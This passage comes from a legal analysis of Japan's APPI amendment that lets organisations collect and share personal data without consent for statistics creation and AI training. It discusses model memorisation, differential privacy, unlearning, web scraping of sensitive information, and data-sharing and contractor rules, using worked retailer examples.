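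The government's description, "extremely low", is fair for a typical document in a very large pretraining dataset. The evidence doesn't support it for text that appears many times, unusual records, or a model fine-tuned repeatedly on data from a small set of customers.

### The protections named in the Diet

Witnesses and Diet members discussed methods known as privacy-enhancing technologies. Watanabe sorts them by when a developer would apply them: before the data is transferred, during training, when the model produces output, and afterwards. Witnesses stressed that developers should combine them. This helps because each method leaves a different gap, as the table shows.

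| Protection | How it works | What it doesn't prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing identifiers | The provider deletes names, addresses and similar details before sharing | Identification from an unusual combination of the remaining facts |
| Computing on encrypted data | The recipient analyses the data without seeing it in readable form | Memorisation by the model that comes out |
| Federated learning | Each organisation trains on its own data and shares only updates to the model | Leaks through the updates, and memorisation by the combined model |
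| Synthetic data | A program generates invented records with the statistical properties of real ones | Copies of real records, if the generator has memorised them |
| Output filters | Software detects and blocks personal details in prompts or answers | Extraction by someone who has the weights and can switch off the filter |
| Unlearning | The developer tries to make a trained model forget particular data | Recovery of information that the method only suppressed |

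Encrypted computation and federated learning mainly address the risks of transferring data. Two hospitals could use them to train a joint model without showing each other any patient charts, but neither method protects a patient whose chart the finished model reproduces.

Removing identifiers takes little effort and eliminates much of the danger, at least in structured data. Without Sato's name and address in the data, an attacker can no longer use her name to find her record. Free text is harder to clean, because a pharmacist's note may mention that a patient used to be the village's mayor.

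According to Watanabe, the government repeatedly indicated that the Commission's rules and guidelines would steer organisations towards removing or disguising sensitive information before they share it or train on it. The Commission had asked OpenAI to do much the same in 2023. The government also said that Japan is technically strong in this field, and that the Commission would study how well the methods work and how to encourage businesses to adopt them. But according to Watanabe's lecture slides, the responsible minister told the upper house that the Commission did not currently plan to require or certify particular tools.

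### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is the only method on the Diet's list that sets a mathematical limit on what a finished model can reveal about any single record. In the usual version for neural networks, the developer calculates how each record would change the model's weights, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the sum of the changes. The noise largely hides the effect of any one record but not patterns that thousands of records share.

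Let M be the training procedure, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases outside that limit. Smaller values of either number give more protection.

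When ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4. Ignoring the tiny δ, no result can be more than 7.4 times as likely with Sato's record as without it. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that her record was in the training data. Studying the model can raise that estimate to at most 7.4 / (1 + 7.4), or 88%. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach at most about 7%. At an ε of 8, the first attacker could in theory reach 99.97%, so the formal guarantee offers almost no protection, although real attacks usually fall well short of the limit.

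In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it had trained from scratch with an ε of at most 2. Google's researchers gave the model 50 tokens from its training documents and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no detectable memorisation. Google described the model as only about as useful as models trained without such protection roughly five years earlier. A company competing to build the best general model is unlikely to accept lower quality unless a regulator requires it, though a hospital that needs a model for one narrow task might accept it.

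Google's guarantee of ε = 2 applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person. If ten sequences mention the same woman, the limit for all of them together loosens to ε = 20, a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. To protect each customer, a pharmacy would need to train its model with everything about one customer treated as a single record, which requires more noise or more customers.

Differential privacy is the closest mathematical counterpart to the idea behind Article 2(13), that the result should describe a large group and not any of its members. If training without Sato's data would produce nearly the same model, it's hard to argue that the model contains information about her. But differential privacy doesn't protect people from guesses based on patterns in other people's records, such as the prediction that led to the borrower losing her loan.

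### Why erasure is hard to prove

A developer may learn only after training that a model reproduces someone's record. The dependable remedy is to delete the record from the training data and retrain from scratch, but this can be extremely expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods are meant to avoid that cost by adjusting the existing weights until the model stops reproducing the record.

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information behind it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. After unlearning, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Compressing the weights to four bits each, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run, raised that share to 83%. The unlearning had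 changed the weights only slightly, and rounding them cancelled much of the change.

According to Watanabe, the government acknowledged to the upper house that no general technique can prove that a model has completely erased the personal information it learned. The government has ruled out prior review and third-party audits, and plans to rely instead on investigations after the fact, guidelines and "appropriate consensus-building".

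If nobody can prove erasure afterwards, the checks before release become more important, yet the government has left those to the developer. The Commission could run extraction tests in an investigation, but it would first need a reason to suspect a particular model. People will rarely know that a model has memorised their records unless someone happens to ask the model about them.

### The European test for an anonymous model

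European regulators have addressed this question more directly. In July 2024 the data protection authority of Hamburg argued that large language models do not store personal data, because their weights contain only statistical relationships between fragments of words. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's privacy regulators, concluded instead in its *Opinion 28/2024* of December 2024 that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

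The Board considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. A model sold to the public therefore needs stronger evidence of anonymity than one that a few employees use on a closed network.

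The Board also said a developer could provide this evidence by documenting how it selected and cleaned its data, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model withstood current attacks, including membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training records. If the documents do not show that the model is anonymous, the regulator may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

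France's regulator, the CNIL, turned the opinion into practical guidance in July 2025. It expects developers to analyse whether their models have memorised personal data and, where necessary, to test them with attacks. It also accepts that safeguards around a model, such as restricted access and output filters, can sometimes take the whole system outside European privacy law even when the model alone would fall within it. This helps companies that offer a model only through a website, but not those that publish the weights, since users can run them without the safeguards.

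Failing the test has different consequences in Europe and Japan. In Europe, a developer needs a legal basis for training on personal data whether or not the finished model is anonymous, and that basis may be a legitimate interest instead of consent. A model that isn't anonymous remains subject to privacy law but may still be lawful. In Japan, the result determines whether the exemption ever applied. If a finished model contains information about individuals, its developer arguably had no right to receive the data without consent. A few memorised records could therefore make a whole project unlawful under a strict reading of Article 2(13), which may explain why the government has avoided such a reading.

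### When protection fails in Japan

Anonymised and pseudonymised information come with an explicit ban on re-identifying people. The exemptions have no such ban, and members of the Diet asked why. According to Watanabe's slides, the government answered that the Commission's rules will require measures to prevent personal information from being restored, and that existing prohibitions also apply. Dishonestly restoring personal information from statistics already counts as improper acquisition under the APPI, and using the restored information for another purpose would breach the exemption. Both can lead to a surcharge, so the government saw no need for another prohibition.

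This reasoning applies to a data broker who attacks a model to rebuild a customer list, but not to a user who asks an innocent question and receives Sato's prescription in reply. That user hasn't dishonestly restored anything, and an explicit ban on re-identification wouldn't have prevented the disclosure either. The developer has to protect against such cases.

The government also said that some link to individuals might remain despite a developer's precautions, because of rare combinations of attributes, unstructured data or membership inference attacks. A remaining link does not automatically breach the exemption or lead to a surcharge if the developer took the necessary processing steps and reasonable technical measures. A surcharge becomes possible if the developer omitted measures that the Commission's rules require.

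By listing these cases, the government conceded much of what the witnesses had said. It also moved from testing the result to testing the developer's conduct, although Article 2(13) excludes information about individuals without mentioning effort. The change is reasonable because no developer can rule out every future attack, and a rule that punished any leak would discourage even careful hospitals. Watanabe advises developers to record at the design stage which measures they chose, why, and to what standard, because they may later have to defend those choices.

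Point 3 of the upper house committee's resolution tells the government to take full account of the risk that AI models identify people or infer sensitive information about them. The lower house text had not mentioned this risk. Watanabe traces the addition to the testimony that training a model does not anonymise the data, and concludes that developers should test what their models reveal as well as clean the training data.

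Identification and inference call for different safeguards. A developer can reduce identification by removing duplicates and identifiers, adding noise, and testing for extraction. These measures don't stop a model from inferring Sato's illness from her shopping, because the inference relies on a real pattern in the population. A developer could block such answers, refuse to build models for that purpose, or limit who may use them. If the Commission follows the committee's resolution, its rules will have to cover what a model can infer as well as what it has memorised. The resolution isn't binding, so the Commission could also choose to cover only memorisation.

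### What the evidence means for Article 2(13)

The experiments do not support a rule that all trained models are free of personal information, or a rule that none are. Two models of the same design can differ in whether they contain personal information, depending on how often records were repeated, how large the dataset was and how the developer trained on it. A regulator learns very little about this by asking whether a project counts as "AI development".

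The Commission's rules could instead require evidence suited to the risk. For a general model pretrained on trillions of tokens, it might be enough to remove duplicates, filter out sensitive details and test whether samples of the training data can be extracted. For a model fine-tuned on the records of 100,000 patients, the Commission could ask for differential privacy calculated per patient, or for tests that report results for the patients with the most unusual records as well as the average. A low average extraction rate wouldn't be enough, because a model trained on a million people still exposes 100 of them if an attacker can extract the records of 0.01%.

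The government has also explained in its answers when a developer escapes a penalty, but not whether a model that still contains recoverable records is itself personal data. This matters most for developers who want to publish their weights. Recipients of data under the sharing exemption generally may not pass it on. If memorised records inside a model count as that data, publishing the weights would breach the restriction, and nobody could recall the downloaded copies. But if reasonable precautions are enough to make the model a lawful statistical product, the developer could publish it with the same records inside.

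## Collecting published sensitive information without consent

Web scraping, the bulk copying of web pages by a program, brings many kinds of sensitive information into AI training data. Watanabe and colleagues give the examples of patients' treatment diaries, posts about religious faith, reports of criminal trials and the websites of support groups for disabled people. A developer that copies billions of pages can't ask everyone mentioned on them for consent. It also can't easily filter out everything sensitive, especially from pictures and video, where a disability or a religious ceremony may be visible.

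Developers can collect most personal information on public web pages without consent. They must disclose what they will use it for, and Article 20(1) forbids them to obtain it by deceit or other improper means. The amendment adds a similar ban for phone numbers, email addresses and other contact details that don't identify anyone. Watanabe advises anyone who scrapes such details to check whether they are bypassing access controls, breaking a site's terms of use or registering under a false identity.

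For sensitive information, Article 20(2) requires consent even if the information is already online, unless an exception applies.

### Why the older exceptions didn't cover scraping

Article 20(2) has long allowed a business to collect published sensitive information without consent, depending on who published it. The publisher must be the person concerned, a government body, an academic research institution, a news organisation, a professional writer, a religious or political group, or a foreign counterpart of one of these.

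A developer can therefore already copy, without consent, a public profile in which Hanako Sato writes that she has Parkinson's disease, or a newspaper's report of a man's conviction for fraud. It needs consent to copy a neighbour's blog post about Sato's illness or a forum comment about the man's conviction. A crawler can't reliably tell which sources the exception covers, because an account in Sato's name may belong to someone else and a news report may appear on a site that copied it. The exception works for a researcher who picks sources by hand, such as a newspaper archive, but not for a developer who copies the web in bulk.

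Another exception covers a business that itself sees or photographs someone whose disability is apparent, as a shop's camera might. It doesn't obviously extend to downloading photographs taken by others. Legal 500 lists doubts about collecting public sensitive data for AI training among the problems the amendment appears intended to solve.

### What the Commission told OpenAI in 2023

The Commission dated its warning to OpenAI 1 June 2023 and published it the next day. It acted under Article 147, which lets it give guidance and advice, so the warning was not an order. Its starting point was that OpenAI must not acquire sensitive information about users or anyone else without prior consent, unless an exception applied. As Watanabe and colleagues summarise the warning, the Commission then told OpenAI to take four steps when it collected data for machine learning:

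- try to keep sensitive information out of what it collects;
- reduce whatever gets in as far as possible, as soon as it can after collection;
- delete any sensitive information it still finds, or make it unidentifiable, before turning the data into a training dataset;
- stop collecting sensitive information from a particular site or source if the person concerned or the Commission asks, unless it has a good reason to refuse.

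The Commission also told OpenAI to state its purposes in Japanese, and not to use sensitive information from the prompts of users who had opted out of training unless it had a good reason.

These steps were hard to reconcile with the consent rule. Unless an exception applied, OpenAI would already have broken Article 20(2) by collecting the data, before it could reduce or delete any of it. In practice, the Commission seems to have tolerated accidental collection followed by prompt cleaning. According to Watanabe and colleagues, the warning left it unclear whether the scraping itself was legal.

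The new exemption resolves that uncertainty for developers who meet its conditions by letting them lawfully acquire sensitive information that is already public. Watanabe and colleagues think the four steps will remain useful as guidance. They say a developer should filter out what it can, rely on the exemption for what gets through, and respect requests not to collect data from a site. Watanabe argues that the amendment builds the Commission's 2023 approach into a more general system, and that developers who train on unprocessed sensitive information risk further warnings or even a surcharge. This is a lawyer's prediction, and the Commission's rules may differ.

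The 2023 warning gives developers a choice between deleting sensitive information and making it unidentifiable. If they had to delete all of it before training, the exemption would have little purpose, because they would have to discard the material it allowed them to collect. If Sato posts about the side effects of her medicine, a developer could remove her name and other identifying details and still train a model on how patients describe those effects.

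### The conditions for collecting

Article 30-2(1) lifts the consent requirement for sensitive information that is "currently public". The October draft gives web scraping as its example. The condition doesn't depend on who published the information, so the neighbour's blog post about Sato can qualify.

Watanabe explains that the exemption covers only information that is public when a business acquires it. The source also matters, so a business that gets a person's diagnosis from a closed database can't rely on the exemption just because the diagnosis also appears on a public page. Watanabe and colleagues add that the exemption probably doesn't cover information open only to a limited audience or information that its publisher has already deleted.

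A post that only approved followers can read would therefore probably not count as public. A forum that anyone can join with a free account is harder to classify. Watanabe treats newspaper articles as public, and many newspapers charge for access, which suggests that a fee or a registration form doesn't by itself make a page private. But that is an inference, and the Commission could define "public" differently in its guidelines.

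The developer must also need to handle the information for statistics creation. Watanabe and colleagues take this to mean that the exemption doesn't authorise a deliberate search for sensitive information. That reading is hard to reconcile with the word "need", because a deliberate search has, if anything, a stronger claim to be necessary than general web collection. A developer studying how cancer patients describe pain needs the patients' accounts and has good reason to look for them. The developer of a general chatbot doesn't need any particular statement about anyone's illness, and can only argue that it needs a very large sample of the web, which will inevitably include some such statements.

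The guidelines on "need" have not yet been issued, and the secretariat presented even its October proposals to the Commission as questions rather than settled positions (Rijo, 2026, *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*). The government told the Diet, when explaining the same requirement for sharing, that an organisation would break the law by carelessly handing over names that were clearly unnecessary and easy to remove (reported by Watanabe). The collection exemption uses the same test, so a developer that keeps clearly unnecessary names in its training data probably also risks breaking the law.

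The collection exemption applies only if the developer handles the information solely to create statistics or to provide data for statistics creation under the sharing exemption. Under this wording, a search company that crawled the web once to build both a training dataset and a search index probably couldn't rely on the collection exemption for that crawl, because the index would return pages about particular people. It would have to collect the training data separately or find another legal basis.

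The developer must publish its name and a description of the planned work before it collects anything. So it seems that developers can't use the exemption to legalise datasets they scraped before it took effect, and Watanabe lists no transitional provision for such datasets. A developer could collect the same pages again under the new rules if they were still public.

Paragraph 2 requires the developer to keep the notice up for as long as it handles the data, and paragraph 3 normally requires it to announce substantive changes in advance. These duties continue after the model is finished. Watanabe and colleagues expect them to last until the developer deletes the training data, which may be years later if it keeps the data for another model.

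### Profiles, newspapers, leaks and deleted posts

According to Watanabe, a developer may use the exemption to collect information about an illness or belief that someone has disclosed in a public profile, and sensitive information in a newspaper article or published interview. The older exception usually also covers these cases, so the new exemption matters most for what other people write about someone and for copies on other sites.

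A developer that can prove where a statement came from might prefer the older exception, because the special limits on later use cover only information acquired under the new one. Ordinary purpose limits would still apply. This is also an inference from the text. Few developers could sort a bulk crawl by where each statement came from, so most would have to treat the whole dataset as subject to the stricter rules.

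Leaked databases are a harder case, and Watanabe doesn't discuss them. Suppose a hacker steals a hospital's patient list and posts it on an open website. The list came from a closed database, but it is public when a crawler finds it, so a literal reading of "currently public" would include it.

Article 30-2(1) lifts the consent requirement in Article 20(2) but not the ban on improper acquisition in Article 20(1). Under the Commission's existing guidelines, a business can breach that ban by acquiring information when it knows, or could easily find out, that someone else obtained it improperly. A developer that deliberately downloads a stolen patient list is therefore probably breaking the law, while one whose crawler picks up a fragment of the list among billions of pages may not be. Once the developer notices the fragment, keeping it would be hard to justify, because a general model has little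 need for it.

The timing rule is clearer when an author deletes a post after it has been collected. If Sato's post was public when the developer copied it, the acquisition was lawful even if she later deleted the post. This also seems to mean that the developer doesn't have to check whether every page in its dataset is still online. Sato would have to rely on other rules, such as her right in some circumstances to ask a business to stop using or delete her data, or the expected requirement to delete data that is no longer needed.

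Web archives complicate this, because many developers use collections of web pages such as Common Crawl, which a nonprofit updates regularly, instead of crawling every site themselves. If Sato deletes her post in 2027 and a developer downloads a 2026 archive in 2028, the archived copy is still public. The developer may collect that copy under a literal reading, but not under one that respects Sato's decision to withdraw the post. The Commission would have to settle this in its guidelines, because the second reading would require developers to compare old archives with the live web before using them.

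### Passing the data on and finding new uses

The October draft confirms that a collector may pass the information to another organisation under the sharing exemption rather than train a model itself, so a company could specialise in scraping the web for AI developers. It couldn't put the sensitive information online for anyone to download, because the exemption requires a named recipient and a written agreement. The recipient can't use the exemption to pass the data on.

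The sharing exemption doesn't require the information to be public, so a collector could apparently pass on Sato's post after she deletes it, even though the recipient could no longer collect it from the web.

Paragraph 4 of Article 30-2 limits the collector to the work or sharing that its notice describes. This is stricter than the ordinary rule, which lets a business change its purpose to one reasonably related to the original. Watanabe and colleagues list later uses such as fine-tuning, benchmarks, safety tests and sales demonstrations, and each has to fit the published description. A developer that plans to test whether its model has memorised training records would do well to say so in the notice, since it will need to keep some of the records for the test.

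Suppose a developer announces that it is collecting posts to pretrain a general Japanese language model. Even with a new notice, it could not use the posts to pick out people for advertising, because the definition of statistics creation excludes that use. Training a specialised medical model on the posts might qualify, but the original notice doesn't describe that work. Paragraph 3 allows for changes to a notice, so the developer can probably go ahead after announcing the new project, provided that it needs the data for that project too. A very different model may need another legal basis. It is unclear whether a revised notice can cover posts that the developer already holds. If it can, the original description restricts the developer only until it publishes a new one. If it can't, the developer would have to collect the posts again and would lose any that their authors had since deleted.

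## Sharing personal data with another organisation without consent

The sharing exemption in Article 30-2(5) covers unpublished information as well as public information. A company can use it to give another organisation its customer records, employee files or even unpublished, named medical histories without asking the people concerned. In the lower house on 12 May 2026, the minister in charge confirmed that a local government could obtain such histories to create statistics. According to Watanabe's slides, the government added that companies and sole traders could also receive them, and that raw records containing device numbers, coordinates and times could qualify.

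Under Article 30-2(5), the provider doesn't need consent to share the data (Article 27(1)) or to use it beyond its original purpose (Article 18). A shop that recorded purchases to run a points scheme can therefore pass those records on for AI training, even if it never mentioned this to its customers. The October draft confirms that the recipient may also acquire sensitive information without the consent that Article 20(2) otherwise requires.

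The exemption lifts only these APPI rules. The upper house committee asked the government to respect any other law that has its own provisions. A shop that shared its members' purchase data after promising never to do so could presumably still be sued for breach of contract.

### Three retailers and a demand model

Suppose a supermarket chain, a drugstore chain and a convenience-store chain want better forecasts of what their customers will buy. Each keeps a dated record of every loyalty-card member's purchases. They approach an analytics firm, which offers to train a model on all three sets of records. The firm wants to keep the model and sell forecasts to other retailers too.

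The retailers can't avoid the consent rule by deleting names. According to Watanabe's May 2026 newsletter on statistics services, the Commission explained in a December 2019 policy outline that whether data is personal is judged from the provider's position. If the supermarket can easily match a nameless row to its own membership database, the row is personal data when the supermarket hands it over, even if the analytics firm could never work out whose it is. The supermarket can almost always match the row because it took the row from that database.

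The retailers could send only totals, such as the number of packs of detergent each store sold each day. Totals like these are usually statistics, which the APPI doesn't cover. They would show sales falling after a promotion, but not whether customers had stocked up or gone to another chain. To find that out, the firm needs records of individual households' purchases over time.

### The conditions for a transfer

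The recipient must be a business that handles personal information or a public body. It needs no licence or accreditation, though a recipient abroad must meet further conditions. It must handle the data solely for statistics creation. The analytics firm may train its demand model, but it can't also use the histories to choose which customers receive coupons. Even a small marketing use would take the transfer outside the exemption.

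The recipient must also need the data for the planned work. Both sides must publish their names and a description of that work before the transfer, so all three retailers and the firm have to publish notices.

Each retailer must then make a written agreement with the firm, on paper or electronically, which clearly states that the transfer takes place under Article 30-2(5). This statement makes it hard for a recipient to claim later that it thought it was buying an ordinary dataset. The statute doesn't require the agreement to list the data or set security standards, but Watanabe recommends that it do both. He also recommends including the bans on other uses and onward sharing, and a clause requiring the parties to agree the wording of their notices.

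In the October draft, the secretariat calls it desirable for the provider and recipient to confirm and record what the recipient plans to create, which data items it needs, and what internal arrangements it has. Some expert witnesses wanted a stronger check, which the Diet didn't put into the act. They proposed that recipients publish details of their organisation, internal rules, expertise and ability to process data confidentially, and that providers share data only if they could reasonably conclude that the recipient was well run.

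Another proposal at the upper house hearing was for the recipient to declare its purpose and the data it needs, and for the provider to review the declaration. Not every provider has the technical skill to prepare data safely, so witnesses thought that some cases would need an intermediary or a shared system (Watanabe summarises the testimony). A shop with two employees also probably can't afford to examine an analytics firm the way a supermarket chain can. But providers have a reason to check, because they may have to pay a surcharge if they accept a recipient's false claims without checking them.

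If any condition is not met, the provider has breached Article 27(1) by sharing personal data without consent or an exception. The Commission also plans to make unlawful sharing reportable, as serious data leaks already are. The supermarket might then have to report its own transfer if it discovered that the analytics firm had never published its notice.

### What counts as needing the data

Article 30-2(5) allows a transfer only where the recipient "needs" to handle the information for statistics creation. The Centrist Reform Alliance repeatedly demanded in the lower house that providers remove names and addresses from medical histories before sharing them. The government refused to require this of every provider, mainly because so much data is unstructured.

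But it did say that carelessly handing over names that are plainly unnecessary and easy to delete would break the law. The necessity test can therefore require a provider to remove names, even though no separate provision does.

The October draft has a more exact version. A provider may not share data if all of the following are true:

- the data carries a high risk of harming people's rights;
- the recipient doesn't need it for statistics creation;
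- removing it is not technically difficult.

The government's answer in the Diet covered only whether data is needed and how easily it can be removed, so the condition about risk is an addition. That condition allows a provider to leave in some data that nobody needs. For example, the supermarket wouldn't have to delete the colour of each member's loyalty card, because the colour is harmless.

More troubling, the condition about technical difficulty lets a provider share high-risk data that the recipient doesn't need, as long as the data is difficult to remove. That is hard to reconcile with a statute that allows sharing only where the recipient needs the information. The condition and the statute are more consistent if the test of need applies to a whole record. For example, the analytics firm might need recordings of customer complaints in which some callers name other people. The names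 would then be shared as part of recordings the firm needs. If the firm didn't need the recordings, the retailer could easily leave them out.

Removing names can also be expensive without being "technically difficult". Deleting a column of names from a table takes seconds. Removing names from a million handwritten notes takes much longer, but software can find many of the names. As this software improves, fewer providers will be able to claim that removal is technically difficult. The Commission's guidelines will need to explain how thorough a provider must be, since no program finds every name.

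The table applies the draft test to the retailers' data. The draft doesn't define high-risk data, so the results are only a likely reading.

| Data | Does the demand model need it? | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products, prices, stores and dates | Yes | The retailers may share it |
| A code for each member | Yes, to follow a household's purchases over time | They may share it |
| Names, phone numbers and street addresses | No | They must remove them |
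| Exact dates of birth | No, if age bands work as well | They should send age bands |
| Purchases of medicines and pregnancy tests | Only if the model forecasts those products | They should otherwise remove them |
| Names in written complaints | No | It depends on whether the model needs the complaints and how hard the names are to remove |

The firm could match customers across the three chains without receiving their names or phone numbers. The retailers could agree on a secret key and use it to turn each phone number into a code, and the same number would produce the same code at every chain. One upper house witness argued that providers shouldn't hand over names and addresses that matching doesn't require. If matching by code works, the firm would struggle to show that it needs the phone numbers.

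The test restricts narrow projects more than broad ones. A firm that announces a model of detergent sales does not need records of what people read. If it announces a general model of consumer behaviour, it can argue that almost any purchase is relevant. The provider could ask why the firm needs such a broad model, but the statute requires only that the data be necessary for the planned work. Unless the Commission's rules exclude some broad projects as too risky, a recipient can obtain more data by broadening its plan.

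### What the recipient may do with the data

Under paragraph 6, a recipient company must keep its notice public for as long as it handles the data, including copies and processed versions. Paragraph 7 lets it change the substance of the notice only if the provider also announces the change in advance. Each retailer can therefore block new uses of its data. If the analytics firm later wants to use the histories to predict where new shops would succeed, and the drugstore chain refuses to change its notice, the firm must leave out the chain's data.

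Paragraph 9 lets the recipient use the data only as far as the published work requires, with exceptions such as uses based on law. This limit also binds individual employees. When Diet members asked about staff who glance at someone's record, the government replied that looking for any other purpose would be illegal. An analyst at the firm who looks up what a neighbour buys would therefore break the rule, even without telling anyone. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect, so the firm would need access logs.

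Paragraph 10 bans the recipient from passing on personal data, with exceptions such as transfers based on law. The ban overrides both Article 27(1), which normally allows sharing with consent, and the opt-out route. So it seems the recipient couldn't sell a customer's purchase history even if the customer agreed.

Paragraph 11 extends the ban to information that doesn't count as personal data. If the firm deletes the member codes and is left with millions of separate shopping baskets that it can no longer connect to anyone, it still can't sell them as individual records. Watanabe explains that this closes a loophole for partly processed information. The firm may sell forecasts and other results that are no longer about individuals.

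A recipient can't use the exemption to pass the data on to another organisation. If a delivery company wants the same purchase histories, it must get them from the retailers, with new notices and agreements. This keeps the original holder involved in every transfer.

Despite the ban, the analytics firm may entrust the data to a contractor, such as a cloud company, that processes it on the firm's behalf under an adapted version of the ordinary rules. Paragraph 14 applies the APPI's duties on security and the supervision of employees and contractors (Articles 23 to 25) to data under the exemption. Those duties ordinarily protect "personal data", meaning personal information in a searchable database, so the paragraph presumably extends them to other material, such as loose documents.

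### Browsing histories and other person-related information

Some data identifies nobody until the recipient combines it with its own records. For example, an advertising network might know that a browser with a certain cookie visited pages about baby food, but not who was using it. If a supermarket receives this browsing history and can link the cookie to a member's account, the history becomes personal data for the supermarket. Under the existing Article 31, a network that expects this must confirm the person's consent before sharing the data.

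Article 31-3 removes that consent requirement when the recipient needs the information to create statistics. Without this article, the retailers could share purchase histories with names attached, but the network would need consent to share browsing histories without names. The conditions resemble those in Article 30-2. Once the recipient acquires the information as personal data, it has the same duties to keep its notice public, stay within the published purpose, protect the data and not pass it on. It also can't receive data under one article and then share it without consent under the other.

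The route also covers phone numbers, email addresses and other contact details that don't identify anyone by themselves (Watanabe). The demand model doesn't need them, so this wouldn't help the retailers' project.

### Public bodies as providers and recipients

Article 30-2(5) lists public bodies among the possible recipients. The three retailers could, for example, give purchase histories to a city that wants to know which districts lack fresh food. The city could use the histories only for statistics creation, and both sides would have to publish notices and sign an agreement. City officials couldn't lawfully search the data for a resident they suspected of benefit fraud.

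Separate provisions apply when a public body shares its own records under the widened statistics exception. Once the amendment takes effect, a city that can already provide health-check records for a table of illness by age will also be able to provide them for training a qualifying AI model. The October draft lists the provisions for which the Commission will write rules on notices and related matters. They include parts of Article 72-3, in the APPI's rules for public bodies, so public bodies will probably have publication duties similar to those of companies.

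Upper house members objected that the bill didn't expressly exclude information about defence and public security, data held by the National Police Agency, or records from the N-System, a network of roadside cameras that reads number plates. The necessity test would limit some of these transfers. For example, a company training a traffic model may need to know that the same car passed two cameras, but a code can show this without the number plate. Still, a few recorded journeys can reveal where someone lives and works, so replacing the plate with a code wouldn't make the records anonymous.

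### How the exemption differs from entrustment

The retailers could instead hire the analytics firm as a contractor. Under the entrustment rule, they can already give a contractor data without consent, and they will still be able to do so after the exemption takes effect.

| | Entrustment | Sharing exemption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal status of the recipient | A contractor, which the APPI doesn't treat as a third party | An independent third party |
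| Supervision | The provider must supervise the contractor | The provider has no such duty; the recipient has its own duties under the act |
| Publication | No special notice | Notices from both sides |
| Mixing data from several clients | The contractor may combine totals but not individual records | The recipient may analyse the data together; matching person by person remains uncertain |
| Reuse for the recipient's own models | No | Yes, if the notices describe the model and it qualifies as statistics creation |

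The rules on mixing come from the Commission's published Q&A on the current law. According to Watanabe, they also bar a contractor from matching its clients' customers person by person, but allow it to use several clients' data to produce one statistic from a larger sample. Watanabe advises contractors to analyse each client's data separately and combine only the results.

Suppose the firm does this for customers who bought detergent in a sale. It finds that 2,000 of the supermarket's 10,000 buyers, 900 of the drugstore's 3,000 and 350 of the convenience chain's 1,000 bought no more detergent from the same chain in the next eight weeks. That is 3,250 of 14,000, or 23%. The firm can report this figure as a contractor. It can't find out how many of the supermarket's 2,000 bought detergent at the drugstore instead, because that would require matching customers across the chains. Watanabe thinks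 such matching would probably exceed entrustment even if every retailer agreed.

The exemption may allow such matching, but the Commission hasn't decided. If its rules prohibited matching, the retailers could still pool their records to train one model, which the firm could keep, but they couldn't learn how customers move between chains.

Watanabe considers some uses hard to justify even under the exemption, including reusing the data to train AI or improve the recipient's own services. Read literally, this conflicts with the Commission's statement that statistics creation includes some AI development. Watanabe's point makes more sense as a warning against new uses that the notices don't mention. For example, a firm that receives purchase histories to produce a market report can't also use them to train an unannounced model. If the firm and the retailers announced a demand model from the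 beginning, training that model is not a new use.

A third option, joint use, lets a group of companies share personal data without consent if they tell people in advance who belongs to the group, what they will use the data for and who is responsible for it. Watanabe considers this a poor fit for statistics services, because the participating companies may change and often can't agree on common purposes or on who should manage the data. At the upper house hearing, a witness said that joint use of pseudonymised information doesn't fully resolve how companies may match different datasets, or who may use the resulting model.

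Entrustment will often be simpler, and Watanabe recommends asking first whether it is enough. If the retailers want only a report, they can supervise the firm as a contractor and don't need to publish special notices. Sensitive data adds no conditions to entrustment if the client acquired it lawfully and uses it within its stated purpose. The exemption is more attractive when the firm wants to pool individual records or keep what it makes. A shared template can reduce the work of preparing notices and agreements, but the exemption may be harder to manage if each retailer insists on its own wording.

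A project that starts before the exemption takes effect would have to use entrustment. Watanabe suggests designing such projects in two stages, with contract terms that take effect with the new law. The firm would keep each chain's records separate in the first stage and could pool them in the second.

### The direct ban on contractors

Until now, the law has restrained contractors mostly by requiring their clients to supervise them. Article 30-3 also bans contractors directly from handling entrusted data beyond what the entrusted task requires. The October draft provides for exceptions where another law applies, or where an emergency such as a disaster or a threat to life makes other use urgent. A similar rule will apply to public bodies that act as contractors.

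Watanabe gives six examples of use outside the task: improving the contractor's own product, training a general AI model or another client's model, analysing several clients' data mixed together, developing a new service, finding sales leads, and adding the data to the contractor's own databases or analytical models. A contractor can't justify these uses just by saying they improve quality. Writing "training our model" into the contract doesn't solve the problem either, because entrustment depends on what the contractor actually does. The contractor must work for the client and follow the client's decisions about how to handle the data.

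Article 58-2 relaxes the rules for contractors that make no decisions of their own, such as a company that types paper forms into a database exactly as instructed. They are exempt from most of the APPI's duties for businesses if the contract fixes the whole method of handling the data and lets the client monitor it. They must still keep the data secure and not exceed the task. Watanabe doubts that a generative AI service could use this exemption if it analyses its customers' prompts and chat logs to improve its model, because it would be making its own decisions about the data.

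The direct ban takes effect together with the exemptions. AI vendors that learn from clients' data under vague contracts will then have to stop or find another legal basis, and the sharing exemption is an obvious candidate. Watanabe notes that the act has no special transitional rule for existing contractor agreements, and advises companies with long-term contracts to review them early.

Moving to the exemption may be awkward for a vendor that also needs the data to provide its service, because the exemption requires it to handle the data it receives only to create statistics. Suppose the vendor runs the supermarket's chatbot and wants to train a general customer-service model on customers' messages. It would probably have to keep two sets of messages, one as a contractor for answering customers and another as a recipient for training. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept that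 arrangement or require the supermarket to make a separate transfer.

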